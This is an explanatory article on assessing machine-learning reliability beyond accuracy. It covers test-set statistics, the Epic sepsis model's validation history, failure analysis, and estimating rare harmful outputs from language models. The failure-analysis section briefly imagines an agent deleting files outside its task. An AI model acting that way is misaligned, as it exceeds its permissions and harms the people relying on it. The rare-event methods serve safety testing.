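# Assessing the reliability of machine-learning systems beyond accuracy

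## What reliability means and what an accuracy score leaves out

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit examples, so nobody has to write every rule by hand. The result is a model, which takes an input such as an X-ray or a customer's question and returns an output such as a diagnosis or a reply. Reliability is the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Assessing the reliability of a machine-learning system means gathering evidence, before and after it goes into use, about how often and how badly it fails. Developers usually start with accuracy, the share of test cases a system gets right, but a system with high accuracy can still fail often once people depend on it.

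### Training data, test sets and accuracy

A developer builds a model from training data, typically examples with known right answers. Checking the model against those same examples would prove little, because a model can fit the quirks of individual examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. Developers therefore hold some examples back as a test set, run the finished model on them and count the right answers.

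In an invented example, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) labels hospital images as showing a tumour or not. Three hospitals supplied both its training data and a separate test set of 10,000 images, half of which show a tumour. The classifier labels 9,500 of the test images correctly, so its accuracy is 95%.

A hospital manager who reads that figure will probably expect about five errors in every hundred future images. That is reasonable if the future images and the test images are, in effect, random draws from the same pool. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of score in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. The test images are new to the model but come from the same hospitals and scanners as the training images.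 Suppose one of the three hospitals uses a particular scanner mostly for patients already diagnosed with cancer, and that scanner stamps a small mark in the corner of every image. A model could learn to treat the mark as a sign of a tumour. It would do well on the test set, where marks and tumours still go together, and badly at a hospital where they don't.

### The definition of reliability and the questions it leaves open

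The definition of reliability comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international technical specification published in 2022. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in its AI risk-management framework, which is now being revised. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that contains the definition, extends it to a system's entire lifetime. NIST also asks anyone who measures accuracy to use a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use, and to document the test method. By that standard, the tumour classifier's 95% is a sound figure for the three hospitals but is unsupported for a fourth.

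Someone has to fill gaps in the definition before a system can be tested against it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asks in a research summary what "perform as required" means, and which changes count under NIST's companion definition of robustness (how well performance holds when inputs or surroundings change). For the tumour classifier, the requirement might be to find every tumour, or only as many as a good radiologist finds. Failure might mean a single missed tumour, or a miss rate above an agreed level. The conditions might include children, portable scanners or neither. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, which is reasonable because the right choice depends on the use, but two careful assessors can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same classifier. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*,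 conclude that a reliability claim is valid only when it comes with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

### What the figure of 95% leaves out

Most obviously, the accuracy score leaves out how the classifier performs at other hospitals. A fourth hospital may have different scanners and sicker patients, and no amount of testing at the original three will show how the classifier does there.

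The accuracy figure also doesn't show how the 500 errors are distributed among patients. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 test images come from patients under 40 and the classifier gets half of them wrong, which is no better than a coin toss. That group accounts for 200 errors. The other 300 fall among the remaining 9,600 images, so the error rate for older patients is about 3% and overall accuracy is still 95%.

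Accuracy also counts every error alike, so two classifiers can have the same score even if most doctors would consider them very different tools. If all 500 errors are missed tumours, the classifier misses one tumour in ten. If all 500 are false alarms, it misses none, but 500 healthy people go for further scans or a biopsy.

The proportion of positive cases matters too. In a screening programme, perhaps one image in 100 shows a tumour, compared with one in two in the test set. If the classifier still gets 5% of each kind of image wrong, then out of 10,000 images it finds 95 of the 100 tumours and raises 495 false alarms, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. Its accuracy is still 95%, which is lower than the 99% a program would score by never raising an alarm.

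Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, which an accuracy score leaves out. If the 500 wrong answers have a confidence of 55%, staff can catch many of them by sending doubtful images to a radiologist, but at 99% staff would have no reason to check them. CSET gives a test of whether a model's confidence can be trusted. Among images to which the model assigns less than a 1% chance of a tumour, fewer than 1% should contain one.

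An accuracy score also leaves out how consistently a system succeeds on the same task. Generative systems, which produce text, images or code, often choose their outputs partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. A system that averages 95% might always succeed on 95% of tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might have a 95% chance of success each time it attempts any task. In the second case, ten runs of a task would all succeed only about 60% of the time. A user who repeats the same job every day would want to know which kind of system they have.

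### Model and system, capability and reliability

In the hospital, the classifier works with other software and people. An archive sends it images, another program displays its alarms, and a radiologist decides what to do about them. If the archive sends the previous patient's scan, the classifier can give a correct answer about the wrong person. If false alarms are frequent, staff may stop opening them. An accuracy test of the model covers none of this, so a reliability assessment should cover the deployed system, which includes the model and the software and people around it.

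Pan and colleagues describe a case in which no single part appears to break. A maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and takes the wrong action. The paper concludes that test results hold only for the exact configuration tested, and that a change to a model, tool or workflow requires retesting whatever it affects.

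They also separate capability (what a system can do) from reliability (what it does every time), and treat average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability. The distinction is slightly less sharp than this, because accuracy measured under the real conditions of use would partly measure reliability. Most published scores don't, because the test conditions differ from those of use and each case usually runs only once, at one moment, without the rest of the system.

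### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

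Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert is most useful.

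Some press coverage reported the AUC as if it were accuracy. Tech Brew (2021), for instance, wrote that the model was "only correct 63% of the time". Calculated from the study's counts, the model's accuracy was about 80%, but a program that never raised an alert would have scored 93% in the same hospital. About 12% of the model's 6,971 alerts were correct.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures comes from differences in how sepsis and its onset were defined. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of the US health agencies. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition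 was not the one that matters to patients or hospitals.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the same model in three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, changing only which of its predictions they counted. The timing of those predictions greatly affected the score.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases flagged |
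|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

A sign of treatment here means intravenous fluids, antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. Such models can use these orders as inputs, so a score may rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. When predictions made after these signs were removed, the model did no better than chance. Part of the drop may be due to how little data exists early in a hospital stay, but an alert that arrives after treatment has begun is of limited use either way.

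Epic disputed the Michigan study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that customers could tailor the model to their own practice (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). But Michigan's threshold was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and changing the threshold would not change the AUC. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model, with 922,754 cases, and also found a low AUC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means that almost all the variation between the results reflects real differences rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular hospital. Epic replied that the review covered mostly first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical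 decision support tools show modest performance*.

The company had begun work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new version switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and replaced the original statistical formula with an ensemble of decision trees that each health system can tune on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

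Andrew Wong, the lead author of the critical 2021 study, also led the largest check of the replacement model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But the sites still differed widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At those 60% thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. Michigan's figure also excludes the 30% of its sepsis patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count came back, when Epic advises against relying on the score. With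 those patients included, the model flagged roughly 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases in advance.

The model's measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing staff the scores. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for federal quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition used for public-health surveillance.

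The way a hospital handles sepsis alerts also affects a model's measured performance. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, since an eight-hour silence after each one greatly reduces their number. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated the same eight-hour silence at three hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged each patient by a single highest score. It was 0.62 when they checked each hourly prediction against whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, and it dropped to 0.53 when they added silencing. They explain that an early false alarm can suppress the alert that would have come just before sepsis set in. These hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, which may account for part of the low hourly figure. Dutta and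 colleagues, with local training and the same eight-hour window, got 0.84.

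## Defining failure, operating conditions and the amount of testing needed

Pan and colleagues require a reliability claim to have a failure definition, operating conditions and evidence. The evidence has to come last, because an assessor can't count failures before defining them or choose test cases before settling the conditions of use.

### Writing the claim

A definition of failure should cover more than wrong answers. Pan and colleagues also count unacceptable ways of reaching an answer, such as breaching privacy or taking an unauthorised action. By their definition, a system succeeds if it detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. That rule needs a limit, because a tumour classifier that sent every image to a radiologist would never fail but would also save no work.

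Reliability assessments often use failures that are easy to count as a proxy for the ones people care about. In a worked example, Pan and colleagues use reports from companies testing self-driving cars in California, where a failure means a disengagement (the car leaves autonomous mode). They point out that this count excludes hazardous driving in which nobody took over.

Assessors also need to divide the number of failures by exposure, which is the amount of use over which they counted those failures, in units such as cases, hours or miles. In the Californian data, Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times Waymo's.

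The right unit for measuring reliability depends on what the system does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest failures per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and failures per demand for one that acts only in an emergency, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. A poorly chosen measure can hide the danger. In air traffic control, for example, a few long outages are probably safer than many short ones with the same total downtime.

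The operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and environment that the claim covers. They include expected changes and any attacks the system must withstand. For the tumour classifier, a complete claim might be that, among adults scanned on the current scanners at the three hospitals, it will miss no more than 6% of the tumours that a panel of radiologists can see.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

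Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out how a system could fail before it does. They list the possible failures in a table and record each one's likely causes, how much harm it would do, what sign would reveal it and what safeguard would prevent or limit it. For the tumour classifier, the table might begin like this.

| Failure | Likely cause | Severity | Sign | Safeguard |
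|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a small tumour | Few small tumours in the training data | High: treatment starts late | A later scan shows a cancer in a patient the classifier cleared | A radiologist reads every image too |
| Raises a false alarm | Scar tissue resembles a tumour | Moderate: a needless scan or biopsy | Radiologists dismiss more alarms than usual | A radiologist confirms each alarm before a biopsy |
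| Misreads images from a new scanner | Contrast differs from the training images | High: affects many patients at once | The share of alarms jumps when the scanner arrives | Staff test each new scanner before using it |
| Gives a wrong answer with high confidence | Training pushed scores towards 0 or 100% | High: nobody checks again | Audits find confident errors | Radiologists reread a random sample |
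| Reports on the wrong patient | The archive sends the previous scan | High: affects two patients | Patient numbers don't match | Software blocks mismatched results |
| Returns no result | A server stops working | Low if staff notice quickly | Unread images pile up | Radiologists read the queue themselves |

The first column should cover the whole system, because the worst failures may have nothing to do with the model. Pan and colleagues suggest looking at four levels: technical components, the loop in which a system acts and checks its work, the behavior of an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps), and the network of agents and people around it. For an agent, a row might begin with "deletes the wrong files". The cause might be excessive permissions, the sign might be an attempt to delete files outside the task, and the safeguard might be a separate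 program that must approve every deletion.

An assessor can rank the rows by multiplying the chance of each failure by its average severity. Suppose a hospital gives a delayed result a severity of 1 and a missed tumour 100. Delays on 1 image in 100 and missed tumours on 1 image in 10,000 have the same risk score of 0.01, though few doctors would consider them equally serious. Pan and colleagues warn that most failures of agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so an average severity can hide the cases that matter most. Keeping the severe rows on a separate list, whatever their scores, is safer.

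The finished table is also a test plan. For the new-scanner row, the team tests the system on images from that scanner. For the wrong-patient row, someone deliberately swaps two files. But the analysis covers only failures that the team thought of, so they need to update it whenever a new kind of failure occurs in use.

### The operational profile

Test sets rarely contain the same mix of cases as daily use. An operational profile lists the kinds of case a system will handle and the expected frequency of each. An assessor can use it to reweight test results by multiplying the error rate for each kind of case by that kind's share of real use and adding the products.

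The tumour classifier misclassified 50% of the 400 test images from patients under 40 and about 3.1% of the rest. If the hospital used it in a clinic where 20% of patients are under 40, the expected error rate would be 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 3.1%, or about 12.5%. The same classifier would therefore have an expected accuracy of 87.5% in the clinic, compared with 95% on the test set.

Reweighting can only use the data that exist. The new estimate is less than half as precise as the original figure because a fifth of it rests on 400 images. If the test set contains no images from some group, no weighting can make up for their absence. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Only three of the projects have at least 40 tasks. The other nine can therefore never appear in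 a 40-task test drawn from a single project, and no weighting of the results will give an unbiased estimate of the full score.

The method also assumes that cases of one kind are equally hard in the test and in use. Reweighting by age, for example, would not correct for a clinic whose scanner produces blurrier images. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They also note that in 1993 nobody knew how to measure the difference between two environments well enough to predict reliability in one from tests in the other.

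### From a threshold to a number of test cases

Even with the right mix of cases, a test score is partly luck. Score each image 1 if the classifier gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. If the true accuracy is p, a single score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one. For 9,500 right answers out of 10,000:

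√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) = 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

Averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve, and about 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore the measured accuracy of 95% plus or minus 0.43 points, or roughly 94.6% to 95.4%. If assessors repeated the test many times with fresh images, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score, which was not common practice for language models.

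The same formula can be used to calculate how many test images a threshold requires. Suppose the hospital requires an accuracy of 94% and the classifier scores 95%. The margin of error must then be no more than 1 percentage point, which takes about 1,800 images. Halving the margin requires four times as many images, so a threshold of 94.5% takes about 7,300, and one of 94.9% takes about 182,000. These figures are minimums, because a classifier whose true accuracy is 95% will score below 95% about half the time. A developer who tests only this many images therefore has roughly an even chance of failing to show that the classifier meets the threshold.

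Only the 5,000 test images that show a tumour count towards the claim about missed tumours. If the classifier misses 250 of them, its miss rate is 5% plus or minus 0.6 points, which just meets the 6% limit. In a screening programme where 1 image in 100 shows a tumour, collecting 5,000 such images would mean collecting 500,000 images in total.

When the threshold is another system's score, both systems should take the same test, and the assessor should subtract their scores question by question, as Miller advises. The same questions tend to be hard for different systems, so subtracting removes much of the chance variation. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if each system answered a separate set of questions of the same size.

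The bell-curve formula is unreliable on small tests. If a system passes 15 tests out of 15, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that there is no uncertainty in the score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on pass/fail tests of 15 to 100 items. The standard 95% t-interval contained the true score only about 84% of the time, and 72% of the time with 15 items. The Wilson interval, which keeps some width even when every result is the same, contained it about 95% of the time throughout. The gap was narrower on real evaluation data, where the Wilson interval contained the true score 96% of the time and the t-interval about 92%.

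### The rule of three

A test with no failures still puts a limit on the failure rate. If a system fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor looks for the highest p that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n failure-free cases, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

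Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. For the tumour classifier, showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 means finding all of 3,000 tumours, which takes about 300,000 screening images. A test plan that allows for one failure needs about 4,700 tumours. Developers who fix a fault and continue testing can't simply count the earlier cases towards the total, because the fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini say that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run in which it causes no failures.

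The 95% confidence level is a convention. *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), notes that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level the 3 in the rule becomes 0.7, and the required test is less than a quarter as long.

### Test cases that share a source

Both the confidence interval and the rule of three assume independent cases, but many test sets contain related cases, such as several images of one patient or several questions about one passage. If the classifier gets a patient's first image wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too, so the second image adds less information than an image of a different patient.

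Related cases multiply the variance of the estimate by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Suppose the 10,000 tumour images came from 2,500 patients with four images each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 2.5, so the images are only as informative as 4,000 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

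The effect can be much larger on real benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, once the calculation allowed for shared passages. Qiu measured the effect directly on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates, by repeatedly drawing 100 problems and recording how much a small maths model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants of each. In the ten-template case, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

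Results on programming tasks from the same project were much less correlated. In SWE-bench Verified, ρ was about 0.03 for a typical system, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

A test with few sources can't show how much sources differ. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results and widened the intervals to match, which restored their coverage to between 93% and 98% on the maths problems. On SWE-bench Verified, ten earlier systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects, though individual systems varied more. A hospital testing the tumour classifier could estimate ρ from an older model's errors before deciding how many patients to recruit.

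### Wrong labels

A larger test reduces the margin of error but does not correct for wrong labels. Suppose 3% of the tumour test images are mislabelled, and these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's own. A classifier with a true accuracy of 98% would then score about 95%. Label errors can also raise a system's score. If the same radiologists missed faint tumours in both the training and the test images, a classifier that learned to miss them would have those misses scored as correct.

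Benchmarks can have error rates far above 3%. τ-bench tests customer-service agents on tasks such as changing a flight. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. If these errors made a perfect agent fail all 24, it would score 52% on the airline tasks.

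Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. On the sound tasks, accuracy was higher for all agents, and calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, was better in most cases. Faulty answer keys can make an agent look overconfident by marking its confident, correct answers wrong. Scores for consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

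Maintainers don't always catch such errors. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual check of 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The reviewers found 68 faulty tasks (34%), and 47 of these were unchanged after the maintainers' update in November 2025.

Wrong labels are also more common among the cases that systems fail, which assessors most want to study. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents. Language-model judges concluded that the automatic checks could reject correct solutions in 74% of the tasks the agent never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When the researchers added the missing requirements to faulty tasks, the model passed about two more attempts out of eight on average, which suggests that the judges were often right.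 *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in image benchmarks built from pictures an earlier model got wrong, because this method selects mislabelled images as well as hard ones.

Having experts recheck only the failures can only raise the score, even though some apparent successes are wrong too. In the SWE-Gym audit, about 26% of the distinct solutions that passed the checks were incorrect. For the tumour classifier, radiologists should reread the 500 apparent errors and a random sample of the 9,500 apparent successes, without knowing which are which.

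Label quality matters most when failures are rare. If a classifier fails on 1 image in 1,000 and 1% of the labels are wrong, a test of 1,000 images will show about 11 apparent errors, ten of them caused by wrong labels.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

In civil aviation, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate by testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

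In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a stricter case, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure, and such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

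Butler and Finelli also examined whether reliability-growth models could shorten testing. Developers normally fix each fault they find, so the failure rate falls during testing, and these models extend that downward trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded stages of repair. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Faults take longer to find as a program improves because those that remain cause failures less often.

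Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by treating reliability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. If an observer knows nothing about a system in advance and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%, and the same chance for a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure.

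Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Measuring the death rate takes even longer than setting an upper limit on it. The typical random error in a count of x failures is √x, so the relative margin of error is 1.96/√x. A margin of 20% requires 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Crashes and injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to compare the cars with human drivers on those measures.

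The software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly in a mailing-list exchange reproduced in Strigini (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the required miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to allow on the road in large numbers, and Jones's calculation assumes that large numbers are already there. His approach would also need 96 deaths to reach an answer, so it is hard to describe as a test. Large fleets are good for checking a claim after release but much less useful for deciding whether to release.

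All these calculations assume that neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini accepts that this is normally false, but argues that a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is clearly too optimistic. The problem is often worse for machine-learning systems, because a developer who retrains a model every few months may have to start counting again each time.

### Prior evidence

Designers have some confidence in a car before it goes on the road, because they have followed established methods, tested the parts and reused designs that have worked. Strigini considers this prior confidence a more realistic starting point than Kalra and Paddock's.

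But the prior evidence would have to be very strong. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, must essentially believe the million-hour figure before the test starts. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

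Mathematical proofs about software can help, but they apply to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining several kinds of evidence also helps, though Littlewood and Strigini expected no dramatic gain. When a developer claims a very low failure rate after a short test, nearly all the support comes from the argument for reliability that preceded the test, so a reviewer should examine that argument.

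### Accelerated testing

Accelerated testing is meant to produce more failures in less time. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do it: run more tasks, use harder or corrupted inputs, or make the surroundings worse, for instance with bad weather or broken tools.

Running more tasks works well for systems that receive inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target, while one that handles one input a day would need 1.3 years. A tumour classifier receives inputs slowly, since a hospital produces images much more slowly than a computer can read them. Its testing is limited by the supply of labelled images, because somebody has to establish the right answer for each one.

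Testing on harder inputs requires fewer labels if failures are concentrated in them. Suppose 1% of tumours appear in images blurred by a patient's movement, and nearly all missed tumours are among those. Finding all 3,000 tumours in a test set of blurred images would put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the miss rate for such images, which would then add at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall miss rate. Getting the same assurance from randomly chosen tumours would take about 300,000 of them. The saving depends on knowing from the operational profile how common blurred images are, and on sharp images in fact causing few misses.

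Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software engineers could often know this. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will very likely hold the normal load, but software tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs that need not look stressful. They thought stress tests were better for finding faults than for estimating reliability. Their objection is weaker for an image classifier whose errors rise steadily with blur, but a classifier that relies on a scanner's corner mark could fail on a sharp image.

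### Estimating the rare failures of language models

Language models pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so a prompt that nearly always gets a harmless answer can occasionally get a harmful one. A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per answer will happen about once a day in a service that gives a billion answers a day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out that events developers never see in testing can occur when a model has enough users.

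Researchers can calculate the probability that a language model will give any particular answer, even one it has never given, and so can measure how close it came to failing. Most older software didn't allow this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to extrapolate from near-failures. For each test prompt, the researchers measured the chance p that the model would produce a harmful output, such as a specific instruction for making chlorine gas. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fitted that line to the ten highest-scoring prompts and extended it to estimate how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

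When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes tried. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. The method fits a line through ten points, so its forecasts are also sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test, and it assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts.

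A second approach, importance sampling, makes the failure more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust a copy of the model until it often produces the unwanted output. They sample from the copy and weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If an output has a one-in-a-million chance under the original and a one-in-ten chance under the copy, each appearance counts as one hundred-thousandth of a failure.

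They tried this on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the settings that were easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the computation needed to adjust the copy. The estimates were still rough, with the 95th-percentile error typically about a factor of 16. The largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than leading models. The method can also badly underestimate the risk if the copy learns one way of failing and seldom produces the others.

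Other methods estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be broken into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before, and a one-in-ten chance is easy to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) does this with the internal activity of very small models. Its method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but another method, which tended to overestimate, did better when underestimates were penalised heavily. A safety audit might reasonably prefer that second method. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a second model and devotes more of its sampling to partial answers that seem to be heading towards the failure. It reports gains on modern large models as well as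 small ones.

All of these methods need someone to define the failure first, so they depend on a good failure analysis. For the tumour classifier, the nearest equivalent would be to study tumours that only just crossed the alert threshold and estimate how many others would fall below it. That could predict misses among faint tumours fairly well, but it would not predict failures caused by a swapped file or a new scanner.

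## What the main assessment frameworks measure

After defining failure and working out how many cases to test, an assessor still has to choose which properties to test for. Five published frameworks each list several such properties, or dimensions of reliability. Two more describe a process an organisation can use to choose its own.

### How the frameworks chose their dimensions

Corso and colleagues wrote their framework for image classifiers that a developer trains once and then deploys. They began with laws and official guidance on AI, including the European Union's proposed AI Act, a US defence directive on autonomous weapons and a draft of NIST's risk-management framework. They set aside requirements on organisations, such as auditing and accountability, and requirements that ordinary engineering safeguards cover, such as data privacy. That left five properties of the model itself. It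 should be accurate on data like its training data, stay accurate when the data come from somewhere else (distribution-shift robustness), and stay accurate when someone alters inputs to cause errors (adversarial robustness). Its confidence should match how often it is right (calibration), and it should flag inputs it wasn't built to handle (out-of-distribution detection).

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) measures seven qualities: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Liang and colleagues listed the qualities that major AI conferences cover, from accuracy to emotional intelligence, and kept those that an outsider can measure by sending a language model text and reading its output. They dropped reliability, along with security and maintainability, because measuring it requires knowledge of the wider system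 around the model.

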